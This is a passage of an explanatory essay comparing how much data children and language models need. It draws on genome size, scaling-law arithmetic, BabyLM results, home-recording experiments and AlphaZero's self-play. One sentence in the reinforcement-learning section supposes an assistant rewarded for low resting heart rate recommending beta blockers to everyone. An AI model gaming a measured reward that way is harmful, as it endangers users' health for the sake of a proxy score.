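Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. The essay gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it is actually about 750 megabytes. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four kinds of letter, for a total of 6 billion bits. Zador estimates that a full wiring diagram of the brain would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many, because a brain has some 10^14 connections and naming the target of each takes 37 bits. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per connection, and even then the genome is too small by a factor of 17,000.

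So nobody inherits a finished network, but a genome can hold useful hints in far less space than a wiring diagram would need. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates how much a person has to learn to know a language, and the genome could hold 500 times that amount. The genome can't contain English, since any baby can learn any language, but its size doesn't rule out a good deal of innate help with learning one.

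In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), Zador and three colleagues tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They trained a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a larger one. A genome of about 2,000 parameters produced a network of 600,000 that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. A network with random connections recognises 10%, and a fully trained one recognises 98%. On colour photographs of things such as cats and airplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than its network produced 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

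On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster. Their learning curves had the same shape as those of networks trained from scratch, but shifted earlier. When the researchers switched the digit network to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch. They also used the photograph network's genome to generate only the first two layers of a network that then learned to read house numbers, and this helped more than copying the trained layers directly. Generating the last two layers instead gave worse results than starting from scratch. So a genome worked very well for a task that the outer loop had already met, but helped with a new task only in some cases. These were small networks and simple tasks, so real genomes may do better.

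People's sample efficiency is most striking on tasks that evolution could not have prepared them for. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) explains in *Reading Without a Reader* that writing is only about five thousand years old, far too recent for natural selection to have shaped a brain area for it. Children learn to read by adapting parts of the visual system that evolved for other purposes. Programming is even more recent, and Patel argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs examples from at least hundreds of experts for each new skill. Patel's essay supports this with job advertisements from companies that supply training data but gives no measurements, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

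Patel thinks evolution mainly contributed something like good settings and training objectives for a learning algorithm that runs after birth. That seems the most likely reading of the evidence. If it is right, evolution explains part of the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because developers would still have to find those objectives.

Developers can already give a network a modest head start without any human text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee and colleagues first trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns that spread across a grid according to hidden rules. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network without this training. It also outperformed a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web pages. Predicting the grids requires working out a rule from examples, which is apparently also useful for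 language.

### Sight, hearing and touch

A child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at a zebra can see much of what the word means, and has already spent years learning about animals and stripes. A model trained only on text has to learn all this from other words.

Measured by what the eyes send to the brain, a child has received more data by age 12 than DeepSeek's model has in training. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene, adds a fifth, the total is about 300 terabytes over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning 12. DeepSeek's corpus is around 130 terabytes at four bytes per token.

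Patel estimates all of a person's experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, several hundred times less than DeepSeek's corpus. Counting the raw signal from the eyes gives a much larger figure because so much of what people see is redundant. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second, while the raw visual signal would fill about 375,000. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 90 megabytes of visual data but learns almost nothing. No one knows where the useful amount lies between 260 and 375,000 tokens per second.

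Patel's better reply is that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, though they miss most of this data. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English through letters spelled into her hand, and earned a university degree. Terabytes of video therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, though they may reduce the number of words a sighted child needs. Blind children also have touch, and they can act on things and find out what happens, which a text corpus doesn't allow.

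Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this claim is weaker. A deaf child with signing parents gets a full language from birth, and the essay doesn't count how much signing the child sees. Deaf children without early access to any language often have lasting difficulties with grammar, so the amount of language does seem to matter.

### Would a bigger network need less text?

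Larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain is larger than any model. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) suggests that a network the size of a brain might match GPT-3 with less data.

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, makes it possible to test this idea at its limit. In a compute-optimal model, as shown earlier, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The penalty for limited size is therefore β/α times the penalty for limited text, and the whole reducible loss is

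L − E = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model pays no penalty for its size. If it reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Cancelling B and rearranging gives the saving in text:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, this is 1.84^3.51, or 8.5. The refitted constants give 7.1. Patel rounds the answer to about 10 and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", because no number of parameters could make up a difference of thousands or more.

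The saving in text is larger for an overtrained model. The refitted constants imply that an infinitely large network could match the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, with 430 billion tokens, or 77 times less text. A network with 100 trillion parameters would need about 500 billion tokens, and training it would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the estimate for Grok 4's training. (If all of DeepSeek's parameters are counted, not just the active ones, the saving falls to a factor of about 8.) Even 430 billion tokens is about 1,400 times what a person takes in.

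The formula also predicts that an infinitely large network trained on a person's 234 million words would have a loss of 3.44, about the same as a compute-optimal model with about 90 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-1. People learn much more from that many words than the formula predicts, so brains do not follow it.

There are good reasons to think they don't. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to one kind of network, trained by one method in a single pass over web text, and a different method can change every constant in the formula. A connection in a brain also isn't equivalent to a parameter. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail, though much of that detail may not matter for thinking.

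The formula also measures next-token prediction, which people are bad at. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at guessing the next token of web text. A person who has taken in 234 million words doesn't reach DeepSeek's loss, so how much text a network needs to reach that loss is a slightly different question from how much it needs to think like a person.

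The calculation does show that making today's networks bigger, without changing how they are trained, would close some of the data gap but leave most of it. We can't tell from it whether the brain's size helps when combined with the brain's own way of learning.

### Learning within a prompt

Those who think the gap is overstated say that the usual comparison is between an experienced person and an untrained network. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much experience matters by disguising the objects in a simple video game, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and monsters no longer looked dangerous. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 minutes on the disguised version, and many pressed keys almost at random. Much of people's apparent speed at learning therefore comes from knowledge they already had.

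A fairer comparison would give both learners their experience first and then show them something new. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once, or follow a new notation after one example. This learning within a prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Attention carries information from the examples to the tokens that follow, and the network computes its answer from both.

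In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants that the difference in sample efficiency between people and models is a puzzle but guesses that it won't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and learning within a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. In an early example of learning within a prompt, a model received a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen and roughly continued the pattern.

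Patel asked why companies pay to train models specially to use Slack if models learn so well from a prompt. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to cover every skill. He expects practice on a broad range of tasks to make models generalise better, as training on broader text did. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised much better.

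A prompt is also short. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a talkative student speaks in 23 days. Someone who starts a new job is still learning after 23 days, and remembers what they learned the next year. A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the session ends, unless software saves notes for it or a developer trains it again. Learning within a prompt is good evidence that a pretrained network can learn quickly, but it doesn't yet replace the slower learning that turns a newcomer into an expert.

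### Cars and robots

Driving seems to be a cleaner test, because most teenagers learn it in a few dozen hours. Patel says it takes them about 20, and argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience.

A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles under the supervision of its software. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 400 million hours, over 4,000 times the teenager's total, which is consistent with Patel's range. Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles on their own, only about 90 times the teenager's total at the same speed, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company trains on every mile, so these figures are upper limits on the real driving used in training.

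Some of the difference comes from the size of the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has about 3,000 times as many connections, and smaller networks need more data. The companies also need more data because they want a car that drives much more safely than a 17-year-old.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, has a good argument that prior experience doesn't fully explain why people learn to drive so quickly. If a general learning program could watch videos, read and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have built one, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Such a network might be too big to fit in a car, but nobody has shown one working in a data centre either.

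In robotics, Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations from people operating robots this way, but as of June 2026 Patel judged that these weren't enough for complex, open-ended work. The operator has a lifetime of experience using their hands, but that doesn't explain why a lifetime is enough.

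### One training run, billions of uses

Patel thinks the gap between human and machine learning is enormous, but says that for many jobs it doesn't matter to a company that sells a model. Every lawyer has to go through law school separately, while a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for.

If people use DeepSeek's model a billion times, the $15 million in rent for its final training run comes to 1.5 cents per use. The $750 million estimated for Grok 4 comes to 75 cents per use over a billion uses, or 7.5 cents over ten billion. The data gap also shrinks as more people use a model. Once DeepSeek's model has more than 106,000 users, its training data contains fewer words per user than each of them has taken in. With 2,500 users, the energy used to train it equals the energy their brains have used, excluding the electricity needed to answer questions.

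This is a strong argument for tasks that many people need done and for which developers have plenty of examples, such as common kinds of programming. But it depends on the model staying in use, and companies replace their models quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. They can still reuse the text, the expert examples and much of what they learned about training.

The economics are worse for rare skills. Suppose collecting expert examples of one task costs $1 million. That is 10 cents per use if customers need the task ten million times, but $10,000 per use if they need it only a hundred times, and then it is cheaper to hire a person who can learn it in a week. Many jobs consist largely of rarely needed tasks, because every company has its own software, customers and history. Patel says even software engineering regularly involves unfamiliar problems, and would bet on more demand for human engineers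 in 2028 than in 2026.

For some tasks, few examples exist. In the first weeks of a new disease, doctors may have only a few dozen case reports to learn from. A model could read all of them in a prompt, so its usefulness would depend on how well it learns from a few examples. Pretraining on trillions of tokens would help only as far as it had taught the model to do that.

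## Experiments that train models on as much language as a child hears

Models take in far more language than people, but word counts don't explain why they need it. To find out why, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child hears and vary the network, the training method or the text. Frank estimates that an average American child hears about 561,000 words a month from adults. At that rate, a child hears 10 million words in a year and a half and 100 million by the age of 15. The BabyLM challenge, the best-known series of these experiments, limits training text to these two amounts.

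### The BabyLM challenge

A group of linguists and computer scientists has run the BabyLM competition every year since 2023. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words. They can choose their own text or use a standard corpus, which mixes conversations with children, film subtitles, children's books, Simple English Wikipedia and recorded dialogue.

Since 2025 the BabyLM organisers have also limited the total text a model reads in training, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times, and in 2024 extra passes through the corpus had raised scores, which favoured teams with more computing power.

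Most of the tests check which of several texts a model gives the highest probability. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to the continuation that makes sense in context. In Entity Tracking, objects move between boxes, and the model has to pick a box's contents from five options. Two other tests measure how closely models resemble people. One compares the words to which a model gives a low probability with the words people read slowly, and the other compares the order in which models and children learn words.

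*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the scores of the organisers' plain GPT-2 models, which have 124 million parameters and train by ordinary next-token prediction.

| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Passing on properties to new concepts (COMPS) | 50% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
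| Everyday physical tasks (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5% | 35.1% | 36.6% |
| Entity Tracking | 20% | 19.1% | 16.9% |

The models learn grammar first and improve most on it. Their scores on Entity Tracking fall below chance, perhaps because some of the wrong answers are things that used to be in the box, which a model that only matches words would tend to choose.

Better-designed models do much better on grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round in 2023, reports that the winners beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of tokens, on the challenge's own evaluation. In 2025 some entries were about as good as a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, a test of grammar. A model therefore needs far fewer than trillions of words to learn which English sentences are grammatical, and the rest of a web corpus mostly serves other purposes.

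### What the winning entries changed

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, is trained both to predict the next token and to restore tokens hidden in the middle of a passage, using the words on both sides. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025. The table gives that year's average scores on the language tests, with the best version of GPT-BERT for each budget.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
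|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words scored higher on this average than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so changing the method helped more than using ten times as much text. But GPT-2 was a weak baseline, because the organisers deliberately trained it without refinements. In the experiments on scarce text described earlier, stronger weight decay alone removed most of a similar advantage, so some of GPT-BERT's lead may come from GPT-2 being poorly regularised.

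AMLM, the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track, also hides tokens, but it hides the ones it predicts poorly more often. The winner in the 100-million-word track was a diffusion model, which fills in randomly hidden tokens. No entry in that track beat GPT-BERT. Yearly progress has been slow since the first big gains.

The organisers changed the set of tests in 2026, so these scores are not comparable with the newer ones. On 8 September an entry from Zhejiang University led the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words, with an overall score of 42.25, compared with 37.38 for GPT-2. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the entry, which an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed and ran. The system added short restatements to the original text. In the last stage of training, it hid more of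 the words near each target, so that the model had to use words further back.

The idea behind the last change also applies outside this contest. Suppose a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a box, and a model must later say where the key is. A model can predict most sentences about keys from the neighbouring words, so ordinary training does little to teach it to remember the move. Hiding those words makes remembering the move more useful for prediction. Even so, the best of the leading entries scored only 29.4% on Entity Tracking, and none scored much above chance on physical tasks.

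Some of the other 2026 entries each improved a single ability. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) passes text repeatedly through the same layers. With 12 million parameters and 10 million words, it scored 71.2% on BLiMP, six points more than a GPT-2 ten times its size, but it did no better than guessing on world knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) used 100 million words and a modified attention step to reach 59.5% on EWoK, the highest score on that leaderboard at the time. The same paper reports that the order in which plain GPT-2 learned words had a weak negative correlation with the order in which children learn them.

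### Lessons, pictures and teachers

Many entrants have tried to imitate how they think children learn. The most popular idea is a curriculum, which orders the text from easy to hard. Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025, and again produced none of the best systems. Other researchers have sorted text by the age of the child it was addressed to, but this didn't improve the models either. Parents mostly don't adjust the difficulty of their speech to a child's level. Curricula may still work in some form. The highest-scoring outside entry on the September 2026 leaderboard has "curriculum" in its name, but it's unclear from the name whether it orders the text or the training exercises.

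Adding pictures has also failed so far. In 2025 the organisers offered a corpus that was half ordinary text and half captioned images. They received one entry, which did worse than the organisers' own baselines. Those baselines scored 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tests, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. The comparison is somewhat biased against pictures, because captions replaced half of the richer text, and entrants had to use ready-made image features that may have limited what their models could learn. Captioned photographs from the web are also very different from what a toddler sees while someone is talking.

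A third group of entries learned from a teacher model. In the best one, a small model wrote story endings, which a Llama model graded for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model was then trained on these grades by reinforcement learning. It scored 54.4, slightly above the 54.1 of the organisers' teacher-based method but below plain GPT-2's 55.4. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces that entrants in the main tracks may now use images and teachers, so entries using either will compete directly with entries trained on text alone.

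If evolution gave the brain a head start, a network might benefit from one too. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Beinborn (2026) trained networks on music, artificial grammars or patterns spreading across a grid before training them on language. These networks reached a lower loss on language than networks that started from random weights, but they didn't reliably score better on language tests, and extra text worked better than any of these substitutes. This weakens the encouraging result with grid patterns in the previous section, because that experiment measured how fast a network learned to predict text.

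### Recordings from 20 homes

The BabyLM corpus contains a lot of text that no toddler hears, such as encyclopedia articles. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead used transcripts of speech recorded in the BabyView project, in which families put small cameras on the heads of children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families and totaled about 2.8 million tokens. The researchers trained one model on each family's speech and others on mixtures. They used GPT-2 and GPT-BERT in two sizes each, from 30 million to 124 million parameters. Every test question contained only words that occurred in the recordings.

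The table shows the results for the larger GPT-2. Guessing gives 50% on both tests.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

Grammar scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of speech, so a kind of scaling law holds even at this small scale. Scores on world knowledge stayed at chance throughout. Mixing data from different families while keeping the number of tokens fixed gave no consistent benefit. Training on two families gave a grammar score of 59.6%, and training on all 20 gave 56.6%, a difference that random variation between training runs could easily produce.

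These amounts are much smaller than what a child hears growing up. At Frank's average rate, the largest family's recordings hold about a month of speech, and all 20 together hold about four or five months. A five-month-old baby hasn't learned much about the world from language either, so the result doesn't show that speech at home is useless for learning facts. It may still be a poor source, since the same models improved faster on tests of meaning and knowledge when they trained on artificial conversations written by GPT-4, which cover more topics than family talk at mealtimes and bath times.

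Li, Zeller and colleagues, in *LittleLearner*, found a similar limit with far more text. They filtered a web corpus down to 88 billion tokens that cover nothing beyond an American primary-school curriculum. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on this text did better at primary-school mathematics than smaller ones, but its size, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt all did little to improve its performance on harder mathematics, which the corpus left out.

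Models trained on different families' speech scored noticeably differently, even when the amounts of speech were similar. To find out why, Feng's team examined 175 features of the transcripts. Models tended to do better when the children themselves spoke more, when neighbouring words were more closely related and when sentence structure varied. This agrees with research on what helps children, but with 175 features and only 25 training sets, some will correlate with the scores by chance. Several of the best predictors also partly measure how much speech there was.

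The team also tested whether the models could predict when children would learn particular words. The models did no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

### Learning from a child's eyes and ears

All these models learned from transcripts, so none could connect the word "ball" to the sight of a ball. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on words paired with images. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar otherwise.

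To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time on 22 kinds of thing, such as cribs and cars, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that the words no longer matched the scenes, the score fell almost to chance. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. But the model trained on the child's data averaged only about 35% on unfamiliar photographs of isolated objects.

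So ordinary association can pick up the meaning of some words from about 1% of a child's waking hours. The words were mostly names of visible things, which are easier to learn this way than words like "because". In a 2025 follow-up, Vong and Brenden Lake automatically transcribed over 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models for each child. All three sets of models learned to match words with objects, so the first result wasn't peculiar to one household.

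*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a report for the Russian science site N + 1, describes a newer experiment that used sound without pictures, led by Uri Hasson at Princeton University. The team recorded what eight children heard in their first thousand days and trained a separate model from scratch for each child. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece. The team trained each model on the recordings in their original order and, to imitate sleep, repeated each day's speech at the end of that day.

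The models took about a simulated year to learn the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Models that received only some of the recordings learned far fewer words. Models without the nightly review did poorly even when they received plenty of speech during the day. This is the best evidence so far that the schedule of repetition matters. However, models trained only on audio don't learn what the words refer to.

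### Why a child's later words come cheaply

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and use it the next day. Frank measured how the number of times children need to hear a word before using it falls with age, and looked for the same change in language models.

Frank started from an older theory called the accumulator, in which a child learns a word after hearing it enough times. In the simplest version, every hearing counts equally. Even then, vocabulary can suddenly take off, because the child may reach the threshold for many words around the same time. Such growth therefore doesn't prove that the child has become a better learner. To test whether children do become better learners, Frank let the amount each hearing counts change with age.

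The model gives each child an ability θ and each word a difficulty δ. The odds that the child says the word are e^(θ−δ), and ability grows with age t in months:

θ = ξ + κ × ln(t/18) + constant

ξ is how well the child learns at 18 months, and κ is the exponent the study is about. The odds of saying a given word grow as t^κ. If κ is 1, all experience counts equally, and if κ is more than 1, later experience counts for more.

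| Age | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% |
| 24 months | 13% | 75% |
| 30 months | 16% | 98% |

With an exponent of 11.5, accelerating returns mean that an hour of talk at 24 months adds about 20 times as much to the accumulated evidence as an hour at 18 months.

Frank fitted the model to records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in, at least three times, a standard checklist of the words the child said. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets. Without acceleration, the model gave absurd results, predicting that some toddlers' words would arrive only at age 21.

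Measuring age from birth, when no baby is learning words yet, can explain only part of the high exponent. If word learning started at 12 months and then went at a steady pace, the measured exponent would be 3 at 18 months and 2 at 24 months. In four sets of home recordings, the number of words per hour hardly changed with age, so the high exponent doesn't simply come from children hearing more as they grow.

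### The same measurement on language models

Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly as much as a child has heard by age three. One set of measurements tracked how well a model predicted each word during training. Another compared 180 models trained on between half a million and 24 million words. Both gave exponents of about 1.

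The models' overall progress followed a power law like the ones in larger experiments. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the reducible loss, whether from one million words to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. Children's returns from hearing more language, calculated in a similar way, increased.

Comparing whether a child says a word with the probability a model assigns to it could be misleading, so Frank applied the models' fitting method to the children's data. The children were still far ahead, with exponents close to the original ones after a correction for averaging over many children.

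That addresses the statistics but not the checklists, which record what parents think their children say. A child who understands "elephant" may not yet be able to pronounce it, so some of the acceleration probably comes from better pronunciation rather than from learning, as Frank partly acknowledges. The study is also entirely observational, so the cause of the acceleration is still open.

Children's brains mature while they are learning language. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined many earlier studies and found that children keep getting better at recognising words up to the age of five, and that this is closely tied to their early vocabulary. A child who has already understood the first half of a sentence has more attention left for the unfamiliar word at the end.

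The other possible explanation for the acceleration is learning to learn, in which what a child already knows about language makes new words easier to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and an unfamiliar object will guess that "whisk" means the unfamiliar one. Grammar helps too, since "a whisk" is probably a thing and "whisking" an action. However, in an earlier simulation by Mitchell and McMurray, letting known words help with new ones changed when vocabulary grew but couldn't create acceleration by itself.

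Hasson's models may not contradict Frank, even though their vocabularies grew like children's. A simple accumulator can also produce a spurt in vocabulary, and a year spent learning sounds would delay the first words and make later growth look steeper. Measuring the exponent on those models would show whether they really learned more from each day of speech than from the day before.

### From small models to large ones

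Learning within a prompt is the closest large models come to learning to learn, and small models trained in the usual way can't do it. The BabyLM organisers tried to replace some of their tests with prompts but gave up for this reason. They point to earlier research in which the necessary attention patterns appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A BabyLM entry may be trained on at most a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens, counting repeats.

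A model's ability to learn new words from a few examples may depend more on how it is trained than on how much text it is trained on. In 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues trained small models on child-directed language by repeatedly giving them a few sentences containing a new word and having them generate another sentence that used it. The models became about as good at learning words from a few examples as a large model trained on orders of magnitude more text. Children don't do this drill, but the result makes it hard to argue that the amount of language a child hears is too small for a model to acquire this skill. Ordinary next-token prediction probably does little to develop it in small models.

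Other findings also change with scale. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* tests models that learn how to split words into pieces during training. In one design, learning the splits raised the average score from 49.4 to 53.7 with 100 million words, but made no difference with 10 million. Houghton and colleagues examined whether models store phrases such as "pick up" as single units, especially when the verb makes "up" easy to predict. In one of their tests, a model with 350 million parameters showed this effect, one with 1.3 billion trained on the same text showed the reverse, and one with 7 billion trained on far more text showed the effect strongly.

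Frank's result is more likely than most to carry over to large training runs, because loss falls as a power law there too, with no sign that later tokens reduce it more than the law predicts.

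## Experiments in learning from trial and reward

When a child asks for juice, the child finds out whether the request worked. Almost all the models in the previous section learned only from what people said, and their own output had no effect on what they received next. Reinforcement learning makes a learner's actions more likely when they earn a reward. Some of the field's founders expect it to replace human text as the main source of machine intelligence.

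### The case against imitating people

Looking back over 70 years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first but later held the programs back, and more general methods using far more computation eventually beat them. Many chess programmers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the machine that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added.

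People often cite the essay in support of large language models because pretraining turns enormous amounts of computation into ability. Sutton expresses doubts in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He grants that these models use massive computation but also calls them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, agrees that the models depend on human knowledge but doubts that there is an alternative for language. A program can play chess against itself indefinitely, and the rules will always determine who won. But no amount of computation will reveal a new slang word or the result of last year's election, so people have to keep supplying such facts. This is a good point about facts concerning people, but it is weaker for chemistry,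 where an experiment can supply facts that nobody has written down.

Sutton's deeper objection is that language models have no goal. He argues that they learn what a person would say next, not what will happen if they do something. He doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal because it doesn't change the world, and he says that without a goal, no answer is better than another. Patel replied that a pretrained model is a good starting point because it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton disagreed, saying that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and that pretraining contains no truth to check the guess against.

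That answer is a valid objection to pretraining alone but not to Patel's proposal. Once a developer adds a reward, the pretrained model's guesses can be checked against it, and they become prior knowledge in Sutton's sense. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a learner in the physical world has to discover the consequences of its actions and can't calculate them from assumptions.

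In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years instead of in separate short conversations, and to act through computers, instruments and robots. Their rewards would come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion of a proposed answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's sleep, activity and resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton think relying on expert opinion limits how good a system can get, because experts can't reward a strategy they underrate.

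Measured rewards can also cause problems. An assistant rewarded only for a low resting heart rate, for example, could recommend beta blockers to everyone. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust how the system combines its measurements. They give no experiment that tests this, and their strongest evidence comes from games.

### Go without human games

DeepMind's first champion Go program, AlphaGo, started by imitating expert players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began in 2017 with random moves and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

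1. A neural network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations, then chooses a move. The chosen moves are usually much better than the network's own first guesses.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its estimates match the actual winner.

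The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better examples for the next round of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero.

| Program | Game | Games played against itself | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days |
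| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

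To test whether human games help, DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. The larger AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm plus human games and hand-designed features. These results are good evidence for the bitter lesson, at least in Go.

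Training AlphaGo Zero took a lot of computation for its time. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel puts the total at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-3 three years later. Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into producing experience. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play games and only 64, of a newer generation, to train on them. Jang has since trained a strong Go program for about $3,000, not counting earlier experiments, but it learned by playing against KataGo, an existing program. At the time of the interview he was still checking whether he could do it from scratch.

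### Why a perfect simulator matters

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so it could try a move, compute the resulting position and take the move back. Nobody can do that with a medical treatment or a business negotiation. The program's search relied on the rules and gave it much of its strength. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

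This kind of search is hard to apply to language. A Go player has at most 362 options, including passing, and a network can learn to judge a half-finished game. A language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more at each step. According to Jang, a search would hardly ever try the same line of thought twice, so counting visits wouldn't show which lines deserve more attention. Half an argument is also hard to score. Jang thinks some form of search may still return, most plausibly in mathematics, where a person can often tell that a path has failed and go back.

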